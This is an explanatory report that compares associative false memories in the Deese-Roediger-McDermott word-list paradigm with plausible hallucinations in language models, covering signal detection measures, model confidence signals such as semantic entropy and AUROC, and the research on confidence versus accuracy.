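# Associative False Memories in People and Plausible Hallucinations in Language Models

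## What are associative false memories and plausible hallucinations?

An associative false memory is a person's memory of something that never happened but is closely related to things that did. In the usual laboratory case, a person hears a list of related words, such as bed, rest, tired and dream, and later remembers hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. A plausible hallucination is a false statement that a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) produces as fluently as a true one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in the text that models learn from.

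The resemblance raises two questions. The first is whether the same kind of process produces both errors. The second is whether a person's certainty about "sleep" and a model's measured certainty about "Chicago" are both about as high as they would be for a correct answer. The two questions can have different answers, since a person and a model might make these errors for unrelated reasons and still both show high confidence.

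### Testing a person's memory

*Escape from illusion reducing false memories* defines false memories as cases in which people believe they have experienced an item or event that is new to them. Psychologists call the word-list method the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task, after its developers, and call the missing word, here "sleep", the critical lure.

Two common tests of memory for a list are recall and recognition. In a recall test, the person writes down or says aloud every word that comes to mind. In a recognition test, the experimenter shows words one at a time, some from the list and some not, and the person calls each "old" or "new". The difference matters for false memories because the person has to come up with "sleep" unaided in a recall test, whereas the experimenter supplies it in a recognition test.

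Calling a studied word "old" is a hit, and calling an unstudied word "old" is a false alarm. A hit rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because someone who calls every word "old" has a 100% hit rate without showing any memory of the words.

Signal detection theory is the standard way to combine hit and false alarm rates. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) describes the basic version, then extends it to police lineups. Each test word evokes a memory signal, which one can think of as how familiar the word seems. Old words evoke stronger signals on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some new words seem more familiar than some old ones. The person sets a decision criterion and says "old" whenever the signal exceeds it. A low ("liberal") criterion yields more hits and more false alarms than a high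 ("conservative") one.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through a case in which new items have an average signal of 0, old items have an average of 2, both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the criterion sits at 0.5. Then 93.32% of old items and 30.85% of new items exceed the criterion. The z values are 1.50 and −0.50, and d′ is 2.00. Moving the criterion while leaving the memory signals alone gives the following:

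| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (liberal) | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 (neutral) | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 (conservative) | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2.00 |

A person can therefore avoid most false alarms by becoming more cautious, without any change in memory, though they will also lose some hits. So a drop in false alarms alone doesn't show that anyone remembers better.

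The formula measures sensitivity cleanly only if both distributions are normal and have the same spread. It can't be used when either rate is exactly 0 or 1, because the z value is then infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of trials, and a rate of 1 with 1 minus that amount.

If people call the critical lure "sleep" old far more often than an unrelated new word such as "butter", "sleep" may evoke a stronger memory signal, or people may apply a lower criterion to any word that fits the list's theme. Both explanations would produce the same rates, so we cannot tell from d′ alone which is true.

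### Memory for events and memory for facts

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of particular events at particular times and places, from semantic memory, the memory of facts and the meanings of words. Remembering this morning's breakfast uses episodic memory, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. Most people who know that fact could not say when they learned it.

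The false memory of "sleep" is an episodic error. The person knows what the word means and that it goes with "bed" and "tired", and is wrong only about whether it appeared in this particular list. "Obama was born in Chicago" is a mistake about a fact, so the two opening examples are not exactly parallel. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, go further and argue that language models have no episodic memory. On their account, a "memory gap" in a model reflects limits in the training data or in how the model's parameters encode it, and not a missing trace of an event. The closest thing a model has to a study list is the text in its prompt, so a fair comparison has to separate errors about that text from errors about the world.

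### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. The software can instead sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens.

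The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (its "weights", often billions of numbers) until its predictions match a large body of text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this as learning the distribution of language. They caution against making too much of the word-by-word procedure, since people also produce one word at a time. It matters more here that pretraining teaches the model to produce text like the text it was trained on. Much of that text is true, so a model that imitates it well will often output true statements, even though pretraining does not target truth itself.

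Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can produce from its weights alone. Context is the text the model can read while it answers: the question, any documents supplied with it, and the answer so far. If someone asks where Obama was born and includes his biography, the model can copy the answer from the context. Without the biography, it has to rely on its weights. Kalai and colleagues draw on an older division of hallucinations that roughly matches this distinction. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt, as when a model miscounts the letters in a word it was given, and extrinsic ones contradict the training data or the outside world.

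A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called a hidden state. Hidden states contain the model's intermediate results in a form that no one can read directly, so researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read them. The researcher collects many answers, labels each one right or wrong, records the hidden states that went with it, and fits the probe to predict the label from them. The probe is often linear, meaning that it only compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector with a threshold.

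It is easy to read too much into a successful probe, which shows only that something in the hidden states correlates with error. As Cheang and colleagues point out, developers do not explicitly train models to represent truthfulness, so the probe may be detecting another property that is correlated with error, such as how obscure the subject of the question is.

### Measuring a model's confidence

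An experimenter can ask people to rate their confidence on a scale from "sure new" to "sure old". For models, researchers usually use three signals.

Token probability uses numbers that the model already computes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", also split the probability between them, so each can look doubtful even when the content is not in doubt.

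Stated confidence is the level of certainty a model gives, in words or as a percentage, when prompted for it. The model generates this token by token, like any other text. Researchers need to test whether stated confidence tracks accuracy.

Self-consistency is how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question repeatedly with random sampling. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong, which is about as inconsistent as three answers can be. A refined version, semantic entropy, deals with the wording problem. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by the Oxford research group that developed the method, sets out the steps: sample perhaps five or ten answers, use a language model to group those that mean the same, add up the probability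 p of each group, and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit. With base 2, H is 0 if all ten samples name Chicago, 1 if the probability is split equally between Chicago and Honolulu, and about 3.3 if it is split equally among ten cities. The system can group answers incorrectly. In one case, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis, where the difference matters.

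Self-consistency can only flag errors that vary from one sample to the next, because ten samples of "Chicago" get the same score as ten samples of "Honolulu".

To compare signals, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve comes from signal detection theory and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible position of the criterion. In memory experiments, the boundaries between confidence ratings serve as the positions, so a six-point scale gives five points on the curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a person shown one old item and one new item side by side would pick out the old one. The d′ of 2.00 in the table above corresponds to an area of 0.92.

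With models, the task is to pick out wrong answers. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, which might be higher when token probability is low or semantic entropy is high. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Below 0.5, wrong answers usually get lower suspicion scores than right ones.

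AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave 95% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC. Its confidence would still be badly calibrated, because answers given 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten, and these would all be wrong. An overall AUROC also averages over kinds of error. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.9 on four-fifths of the wrong answers and 0.5 on the remaining fifth, its overall AUROC would be a respectable 0.82, even though it did no better than chance on one kind of mistake.

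### Hallucination or confabulation?

Researchers do not agree on what to call the model's error. Both usual terms come from psychiatry, where a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus and confabulation is the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" for language models because a model that makes up a fact is not perceiving anything. De Boer and colleagues agree, but they exclude cases where the training data contained the mistake, since the model is then misinformed. The US standards institute's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST, 2024) applies "confabulation" more broadly, to any false content that a system presents confidently, including output that contradicts the prompt.

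Machine-learning researchers have also given "confabulation" narrower technical meanings, which conflict even between two papers that share an author, Yarin Gal. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the journal paper behind the Oxford post, reserve the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D) under identical instructions. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" for an error that persists, with no expression of doubt, through every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any variation brings out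 the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". (The name comes from the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.) The wrong answer about sotorasib is therefore a confabulation by the first definition and a semantic illusion by the second.

In this report, "hallucination" is the general term for a plausible false statement that a model outputs without expressing doubt in its wording. Such a statement can still have a low token probability or vary between samples. Cheang and colleagues call a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it is driven by a strong learned association with the subject of the question, such as "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. An unassociated hallucination draws on little or nothing that the model has learned about the subject. Their example is "Portland" as the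 birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has no relevant knowledge. "Confabulation" has its clinical meaning here, except where a named paper uses it differently.

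## How do people confidently remember words that were never presented?

The word-list method began as an attempt to predict mistakes in recall. James Deese, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, read 12-word lists to 50 undergraduates, who recalled each list immediately. Each list contained the words people most often give in response to another word, which he left out. *On the Prediction of Occurrence of Particular Verbal Intrusions in Immediate Recall* (1959) reports that 44% of the students recalled the missing word on the most effective list, while hardly anyone did on some other lists. The effective lists were those whose words had strong associations to the missing word. Associations from the missing word to the list words were strong for every list, so they could not explain the difference. Psychologists now call the missing word the critical lure, and they use the term backward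 associative strength for how often a list word, given as a cue, makes people think of it.

### The 1995 experiments

Few researchers took up Deese's finding until Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in *Creating False Memories* (1995). In their first experiment, 36 students heard six of Deese's most effective lists in class and wrote down what they could remember after each one, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the studied words and 40% of the critical lures. People recall the first few and last few words of a list much better than the rest, and the students recalled the lures about as often as the studied words from the middle. They wrote down some other unstudied word on only 14% of lists.

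After the sixth list, the students rated 42 words on a four-point scale from "sure new" to "sure old":

| Test word | "Sure old" | "Probably old" | Total called old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| Critical lure | 58% | 26% | 84% |
| Weakly related, unstudied | 4% | 17% | 21% |
| Unrelated, unstudied | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The students accepted lures almost as often as studied words, though they were somewhat less often "sure" of the lures. This recognition result has two weaknesses. The students had already tried to recall every list, so someone who had wrongly written "sleep" might have recognized it from their own answer sheet. "Sleep" is also a common word, which might seem familiar even to people who had not just heard "bed" and "rest".

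The second experiment dealt with both problems. Roediger and McDermott prepared 24 lists of 15 words, and each of 30 students heard 16 of the lists. After eight of these, the students tried to recall the words. After the other eight, they did arithmetic instead. The eight lists a student never heard gave a baseline for how often people accept such words without hearing the list. On the lists they tried to recall, the students produced 62% of the studied words and 55% of the lures. They recalled 47% of the words in positions 4 to 11, so they produced the lures, which nobody had read out, slightly more often than words from the middle of the list.

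On the recognition test, the students also made a remember/know judgment about each word they called old. "Remember" meant they could mentally relive hearing the word. "Know" meant they were confident it had been on a list but could not relive hearing it.

| Test word | Called old | "Remember" | "Know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied, list recalled earlier | 79% | 57% | 22% |
| Lure, list recalled earlier | 81% | 58% | 23% |
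| Studied, arithmetic instead | 65% | 41% | 24% |
| Lure, arithmetic instead | 72% | 38% | 34% |
| List word, list never heard | 11% | 2% | 9% |
| Lure, list never heard | 16% | 3% | 13% |

Students accepted only 16% of the lures when they had not heard the related words, so most of the false recognition came from hearing those words. It did not require earlier recall, since students accepted 72% of the lures when they did arithmetic after the list instead of recalling it.

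Roediger and McDermott had expected students to give "know" judgments for the lures, because they thought that hearing a dozen related words would make a lure seem familiar without giving students any memory of hearing it. Instead, when students had tried to recall a list earlier, they gave "remember" judgments to 72% of the lures they accepted, the same share as for studied words. When they had done arithmetic instead of recalling the list, the shares were 53% for lures and 63% for studied words. Trying to recall a list therefore seems to have made the false memories more vivid, and it removed the difference between lures and studied words.

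Memory for such lists is still mostly accurate, and the errors are concentrated on one predictable word per list. A student who recalled 62% of a 15-word list produced about nine correct words, while students on average falsely recalled the lure for about half the lists. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, cites a review of more than 100 studies with these lists, in which a freely recalled word had about a 90% chance of being correct.

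### Some lists work much better than others

Stadler, Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, measured the effect for 36 lists designed to produce it. After hearing the list for "window", with words such as door, glass, pane and shade, 65% of people falsely recalled "window", and 84% falsely recognized it on a later test. For "sleep", the figures were 61% and 80%. At the other extreme, about 10% falsely recalled "king" after hearing its list.

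The lists do not always rank in the same order for false recall and false recognition. People falsely recognized "cold" as often as "window", but only 42% falsely recalled "cold", perhaps because a recognition test supplies the word.

This variation makes it hard to give a single rate of false memory. Researchers often choose the most effective lists, and the 18 that produced the most false recall in these norms averaged about 51%. Their results show how often the error occurs under favorable conditions, but are little guide to how often people misremember related words in ordinary life. Still, the effect is not limited to a few English lists. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, review replications in several European languages and in Chinese and Japanese.

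### Which voice said the missing word?

When people say they "remember" a word, they report only that some detail came back. To find out what kind of detail, several researchers have asked people about the voice that spoke the word. According to Coane and colleagues, people in an early study by Payne and colleagues (1996) confidently attributed lures to a voice, although nobody had spoken those words.

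Roediger, McDermott and colleagues (2004), in *Illusory Recollection of Voices*, used two voices to read word lists and varied how they divided the lists between them. When one voice read a whole list, people often said that it had also spoken the lure, the related word that was never presented, even though they were free to give no answer. They might have inferred this without falsely remembering a sound, since a person who accepts "sleep" could reason that it came from whoever read "bed" and "tired". But people also assigned lures to one of the voices when the two shared a list, where that inference is unavailable because either voice could have spoken the missing word.

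Dewhurst and Farrand (2004) asked people to explain their judgments after studying lists of category members, such as planets or relatives. According to DeSoto's (2011) master's thesis on false memory, *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt*, about 36% of the explanations for false "remember" judgments mentioned associations, or words that the person could have thought of while studying. One person "remembered" the unstudied word "cousin" because "brother" and "sister" had been on the list. This person took a genuine memory of related words as evidence for "cousin", so at least some false "remember" judgments rest on accurate memories of other words.

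True memories contain somewhat more perceptual detail on average. In *Evaluating Characteristics of False Memories*, Mather, Henkel and Johnson (1997) had people listen to word lists and then rate their memories on a questionnaire that asked separately about sounds, feelings and other qualities. Memories of unpresented lures had less auditory detail and fewer remembered feelings and reactions than memories of studied words. A simple choice between "remember" and "know" can hide this difference, because people may choose "remember" whether the detail is faint or rich. Some false memories are also more detailed than some true ones, so a person can't tell for certain from the detail in one memory whether the word was on the list.

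### What happens after a delay?

In the experiments so far, people heard 12 or 15 words, more than anyone can keep in mind at once. Campoy, Linde and colleagues (2026), in *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, tested whether the error needs an overloaded memory by using lists of only five words. Their 190 Spanish students saw, for example, the Spanish words for branch, pine, squirrel, forest and leaves, where the lure was "tree". They took the test immediately or after 3, 9 or 27 seconds. During the delay, they matched written numbers to digits, which kept them from rehearsing the list.

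Each test showed eight words together: three from the list, the lure, two more weakly associated words (here "garden" and "park") and two unrelated ones. The experimenters had told the students that some test words would be related to the list and might mislead them. The estimated chances of accepting each kind of word were as follows:

| Delay | Studied word | Critical lure | Weaker associate | Unrelated word |
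|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 11.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 seconds | 88.6% | 17.9% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 9 seconds | 83.6% | 21.8% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 27 seconds | 81.4% | 26.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

Some students wrongly recognized "tree" less than a second after the last of five related words had disappeared. False recognition of related words more than doubled within half a minute, while recognition of studied words fell. False recognition of unrelated words hardly changed, which suggests that students were not simply more inclined to say "old" as memory faded. Campoy and colleagues suggest that the sounds of the words fade faster than their shared meaning. The 11.7% error rate is probably high for five-word lists in general, because the researchers used only lists that had reliably produced the error in a pilot study.

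The evidence is less consistent for delays of days and weeks. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that tested memory for the same lists after different delays. Recall of studied words nearly always declined, while recall of lures sometimes declined more slowly, sometimes stayed level and occasionally rose. In one of the studies, people recalled five lists immediately, a week later or three weeks later. After longer delays, they recalled fewer studied words and were less confident about those they did recall, but their recall of lures and their confidence in it did not change.

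Several experiments in the review found that people recalled a larger share of the lures than of the studied words after delays of one day to two months. In the two-month study, recall of lures fell between two weeks and two months while recall of studied words held steady, but recall of lures was still higher at both points.

The claim that false memories outlast true ones has better support for recall than for recognition. Campoy and colleagues report that in most studies comparing an immediate recognition test with one given two or seven days later, false recognition fell about as much as true recognition did. They know of no long-term recognition study in which false recognition rose once the researchers had corrected for people's general tendency to say "old". The rise they found over 27 seconds therefore can't be extended to days.

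Sleep during the delay also seems to affect what people recall. Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023), in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, fixed their plan in advance and tested 488 people, because earlier studies had been small and had disagreed. Participants studied 20 eight-word lists. Some recalled them immediately, and others about 12 hours later, after either a night's sleep or a day awake. Those who had slept recalled more of the studied words and made fewer unrelated errors than those who had stayed awake. Once the researchers adjusted for unrelated errors, the people who had slept also recalled more lures. Sleep seems to have helped people keep both the words and the theme.

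### Why a stricter criterion leaves many lures

If people are "sure" of 58% of lures and 75% of studied words, their confidence is only a weak guide to which words were studied. Signal detection theory shows how weak a guide one might expect it to be. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose that familiarity varies around a mean of 0 for unrelated words, 1.2 for critical lures and 1.6 for studied words, with a variance of 1 in each case. A loose and a strict criterion then give these rates:

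| Criterion | Unrelated words accepted | Lures accepted | Studied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 58% | 73% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 21% | 34% |

Raising the criterion from 1.0 to 2.0 removes about 86% of the errors on unrelated words but only 63% of the errors on lures. It also removes more than half of the correct recognitions. If the person calls words above 2.0 "sure old", 94% of those answers would be right on a test with equal numbers of studied and unrelated words. On a test with equal numbers of studied words and lures, 62% would be right, hardly better than the 56% with a criterion of 1.0. Familiarity separates studied words from unrelated ones with an AUROC of 0.87, and from lures with an AUROC of 0.61.

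A person with these memories would have reliable confidence about unrelated words that were never presented, but unreliable confidence about never-presented words associated with the studied ones. They would not be generally careless or badly calibrated, and a test made up mostly of unrelated words would never reveal the problem.

### Confidence can be higher for wrong answers

DeSoto and Roediger (2014), in *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events*, measured how confidence related to accuracy for each kind of word. People studied words from several categories, rather than lists built around one critical lure, then took a recognition test and rated their confidence in each answer. For studied words, higher confidence went with higher accuracy by three measures. For unstudied words from the same categories, the correlation was zero or negative.

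DeSoto gives figures for a study of this type with Roediger. People studied 15 words from each of 10 categories. The experimenters left out the five most typical members of each category (for birds, a word like "robin") as well as five rare ones. They then computed, for each test word, how accurate people were on average and how confident they were, and correlated the two across words:

- For all words together, the correlation was 0.29.
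- For the 150 studied words, it was 0.70.
- For the 50 most typical unstudied words, it was −0.54.

The overall correlation of 0.29 combines a strong positive correlation with a fairly strong negative one, even though it looks like a weak but useful relationship. The negative correlation means that people were most confident about the lures they most often got wrong.

Differences between words could affect this comparison, since "robin" is a more common word than most of the bird names on the list. In the first experiment of the thesis, DeSoto therefore had 44 students study half of the words from each category, and reversed the halves for different students so that every word was studied by some and a lure for others. The students still often accepted unstudied words with high confidence when those words were typical of their category.

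The correlation between confidence and accuracy also depends on the method of analysis. In *Confidence and memory*, Roediger and DeSoto (2014) found negative correlations for omitted typical words with some methods but not with others. A researcher can ask whether the words people are most confident about are the ones they get right, whether more confident people make fewer errors, or whether a person's confident answers are more accurate than their hesitant ones. The answers can differ for the same data. Results also differ between kinds of test. When Smith, Ward and colleagues (2000) had people recall category members and rate their confidence, they found no relation between confidence and false recall.

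Koriat reanalyzed recognition data from Kurdi and colleagues (2016) and reported four averages that show how confidence can be higher for errors than for correct answers. The last column comes from the illustration above, with the criterion at 1.0, and gives the average distance between a word's familiarity and the criterion. A common assumption is that people feel more confident when this distance is larger.

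| Word and answer | Mean confidence (Kurdi and colleagues) | Mean distance from criterion (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, "old" (right) | 72.1 | 1.06 |
| Strong lure, "old" (wrong) | 64.8 | 0.88 |
| Strong lure, "new" (right) | 58.2 | 0.73 |
| Studied, "new" (wrong) | 54.2 | 0.62 |

People are more confident in correct answers than wrong ones for studied words, but less confident in correct answers for lures. The invented numbers reproduce the order of the real ones because most lures in the illustration lie above the criterion. A typical lure therefore gets a fairly confident "old", while the few called "new" fall just below the criterion and get less confident answers. Four averages are too few to test the model, but they show that one rule, that stronger familiarity means a more confident "old", is enough to produce the reversal.

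The table also shows that people were about seven points more confident in correct "old" answers than in "old" answers to lures. Higher confidence is therefore weakly associated with accuracy when true recognitions are compared with false ones, even though it is associated with errors when only the lures are considered. A report of "the" relationship between confidence and accuracy can refer to either comparison.

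### Confidence follows the popular answer

The same reversal occurs with facts. Many people confidently choose Sydney when asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Psychologists call a question deceptive if most people get it wrong in this way. A wrong answer to such a question is a closer human counterpart to "Obama was born in Chicago" than a false memory from a word list, because the mistake is about the world rather than a recent event.

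In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008), people answered general-information questions and rated their confidence. Those who chose the most popular answer to a question were more confident than those who didn't, even when that answer was wrong. Koriat named this the consensuality principle. Confidence usually predicts accuracy because the popular answer is usually correct.

Koriat's later paper brings together 16 experiments, 11 from his own laboratory, and the reversal appeared in all of them. Participants guessed the meanings of foreign words, compared the lengths of lines, predicted other people's preferences and judged which of two cities lay farther north. In Sampaio and Brewer's (2009) experiment on memory for sentences, people who had read that a hungry python "caught" a mouse often accepted a sentence in which it "ate" the mouse. On misleading sentences like that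 one, they were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

In most of these experiments, the popular answer was correct for most questions, so Koriat also chose items ranging from those that nobody gets right to those that everybody does. Confidence across these items formed a U shape, high at both ends and low in the middle, where opinion was divided.

Koriat explains the pattern with his self-consistency model. To answer a question, a person brings to mind a few considerations, picks the option that most of them favor, and feels more confident the more they agree. People who live in the same world draw on much the same considerations. For the Australian question, most of these might point to Sydney because it is the largest city, it appears in the news, and people can picture its opera house.

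A small calculation, again only an illustration, shows why the majority would also be the more confident group. Let each person think of five considerations, and let each one favor Sydney with a probability of 70%. Then 84% of people choose Sydney, and on average 77% of their considerations agree with that choice. The 16% who choose Canberra have, on average, only 64% agreement. They are right, and they have less reason to feel sure. (The model shares its name with the measure for language models, but here the repeated samples are considerations in one person's mind, not whole answers to a repeated question.)

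Word lists do not fit the principle perfectly. Koriat's 16 experiments include two by Roediger and DeSoto, in which people correctly rejected the related lures 56% to 57% of the time. "New" was the more popular answer to these lures on average, yet people were more confident when they said "old". Most people may still have accepted some of the lures, which the average would not show. People may also be surer when they recognize something than when they don't, because the feeling of recognition gives them positive evidence. The two explanations are hard to separate in an old/new test, because "old" is always right for a studied word and always wrong for a lure.

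### How this fits with evidence that confidence is informative

Outside these special cases, psychologists have mostly found that people's more confident answers are more likely to be correct. For ordinary general-knowledge questions, Koriat cites average within-person correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0.68 when people chose between answers and 0.87 when they supplied their own. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that even eyewitness confidence is usually a highly reliable sign of accuracy if the police use appropriate procedures. Tekin, DeSoto and colleagues (2021) go further in *Applying confidence accuracy characteristic plots to old/new recognition memory experiments*, summarizing the lineup research as showing that high confidence meant high accuracy in every study of adults with an unbiased lineup.

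Koriat objects that such results depend on the questions researchers happen to use. People got 53% right on two-choice questions that Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) wrote informally, but 72% right on questions that the researchers drew at random from a defined set. A random sample contains few deceptive items, because people have learned what the world is mostly like. An experimenter who samples fairly will therefore find that confidence predicts accuracy. This is true of typical questions, but it doesn't show that people have a general ability to detect their own errors.

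The two bodies of evidence are compatible if the link between confidence and accuracy depends on what the wrong alternative is. In *The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, Roediger, Wixted and DeSoto conclude that the correlation between the two can be positive, zero or negative, depending on the circumstances. In an unbiased lineup, the suspect does not stand out from the other faces, so a witness has no particular reason to pick an innocent suspect over the others. People do have a reason to pick a critical lure, because the experimenter chose every word on the list for its association with the lure. An innocent suspect who looked very much like the culprit would be in the same position as the lure, and a witness's high confidence would then be much weaker evidence.

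## What causes false recall in people?

Most explanations of false recall start from one of two theories. In activation-monitoring theory, hearing "bed" and "rest" brings "sleep" to mind, perhaps without the person noticing, and the person later mistakes it for a word they heard. In fuzzy-trace theory, people store the meaning of a list separately from its exact words, and they recall "sleep" because it fits that meaning. Either theory can explain the basic effect, so the more useful evidence comes from lists and conditions where they predict different results.

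### Activation and monitoring

Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, explain the first theory with a list built around "chair". The theory treats long-term memory as a network of words joined by links of different strengths, and the error arises in four steps:

1. The person hears "table". This activates the word "table" in the network, and some activation spreads to the words linked to it, including "chair".
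2. "Sit", "desk", "recliner" and the rest do the same. Many other words get activation from one or two list words, but "chair" gets it from most of them.
3. At the test, highly activated words come to mind easily or seem familiar. These include both the studied words and "chair".
4. The person checks whether each candidate was really on the list. Words they heard usually come with details such as the sound of the voice, while words they only thought of usually don't. If the check fails, the person reports "chair".

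The fourth step, monitoring, comes from the source-monitoring framework, a broader account of how people decide where a memory came from. Activation produces the error, and monitoring limits it. The theory does not require people to think of "chair" consciously during the list, but if they do, they may rehearse it with the real words and so give it some of the same details.

### How well association predicts false recall

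To measure backward associative strength, researchers give a large group of people one word and ask for the first word it brings to mind. About 64% of people answer "sleep" to "bed", so "bed" has a strength of 0.64. Adding up the strengths for all 15 words in a list gives a rough measure of how much activation reaches the lure:

| Critical lure | Sum of strengths | False recall | False recognition |
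|---|---|---|---|
| sleep | 6.47 | 61% | 80% |
| sweet | 2.58 | 54% | 78% |
| bitter | 0.16 | 1% | 26% |
| window | 2.76 | 65% | 84% |
| king | 3.45 | 10% | 27% |

Someone who gave one response to each word on the "sleep" list would say "sleep" six or seven times on average. For the "bitter" list, they would most likely never say "bitter".

The direction of the association matters. For example, 44% of people answer "sweet" when given "bitter", but only 2% answer "bitter" when given "sweet". The "bitter" list consists of words that "bitter" brings to mind, such as sour, lemon and chocolate, but few of them bring "bitter" to mind.

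The theory's developers tested this more systematically with a regression analysis of 55 lists, whose false recall rates ranged from 1% to 65%. They used seven measures to predict each list's rate. Backward associative strength was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. Strength in the other direction, from the lure to the list words, had almost no correlation with false recall. The only other measure that contributed independently was how many of the studied words people recalled. The better they recalled a list, the less often they recalled its lure (a correlation of −0.43). Together, the seven measures accounted for 68% of the variation between lists. Because the false recall rates contain some measurement error, even a perfect set of predictors could account for only about 81%.

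The second result fits the monitoring step, since people who remember the real words in detail can more easily tell that the lure lacks such detail. The result counts against a simple version of the theory in which recalling each list word at the test activates the lure further, because that version predicts more false recall for well-remembered lists.

The same two measures predicted false recognition, though less well. The seven measures accounted for 48% of the variation, and recall of the list was a slightly better predictor than associative strength. The recognition test came after the recall tests, so part of this pattern may have carried over from recall.

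Experiments that deliberately vary association also suggest that it causes the errors, which a correlation across existing lists can't show. Knott, Dewhurst and Howe (2012) found more false recall and false recognition for lists with high backward associative strength in *What Factors Underlie Associative and Categorical Memory Illusions?* Errors were also more common when the list words had few associations with one another, a factor that made no difference in the 55-list analysis. *The role of backward associative strength in false recognition of DRM lists* (2017) cites seven studies in which backward strength mattered and describes the results for forward strength as less consistent.

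Associative strength alone doesn't predict how rarely people recall "king". Its list has more total strength than the "window" list, yet people recall its lure less than a sixth as often. They may notice that "king" is missing from a list containing queen, throne and crown, and so rule it out.

The regression also bears on whether lures evoke a stronger memory signal or people just apply a lower criterion to words that fit the theme. Miller and Wolford (1999) defended the second explanation. If they were right, false recall should depend on forward strength, which is how readily the lure reminds people of the list words, but the two had almost no correlation. The analysis might have missed an effect because all 55 lists had fairly high forward strength. But in that case people should have lowered their criterion for all the lures, and many lists still failed to produce errors.

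### Two records of the same list

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store two records of a list at the same time. The verbatim trace holds an item's context and its surface features, such as spelling, font or color. The gist trace holds its meaning and its relations to other items. Liu and Brainerd (2026), in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, give the example of a person who studied "pine", "oak" and "willow" and then sees "maple" on a test. If the person retrieves only the gist, that there were some trees, "maple" seems right. If they retrieve the verbatim traces, they can reject "maple" because they remember reading the other three names instead. Rejecting an item this way is called recollection rejection, and people can also do it deliberately.

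A strong gist trace can make a lure seem familiar, and it can also give people a vivid illusion of having heard or seen the word. Brainerd and his colleagues call this phantom recollection. It would explain why students in the 1995 experiments so often said they "remembered" lures.

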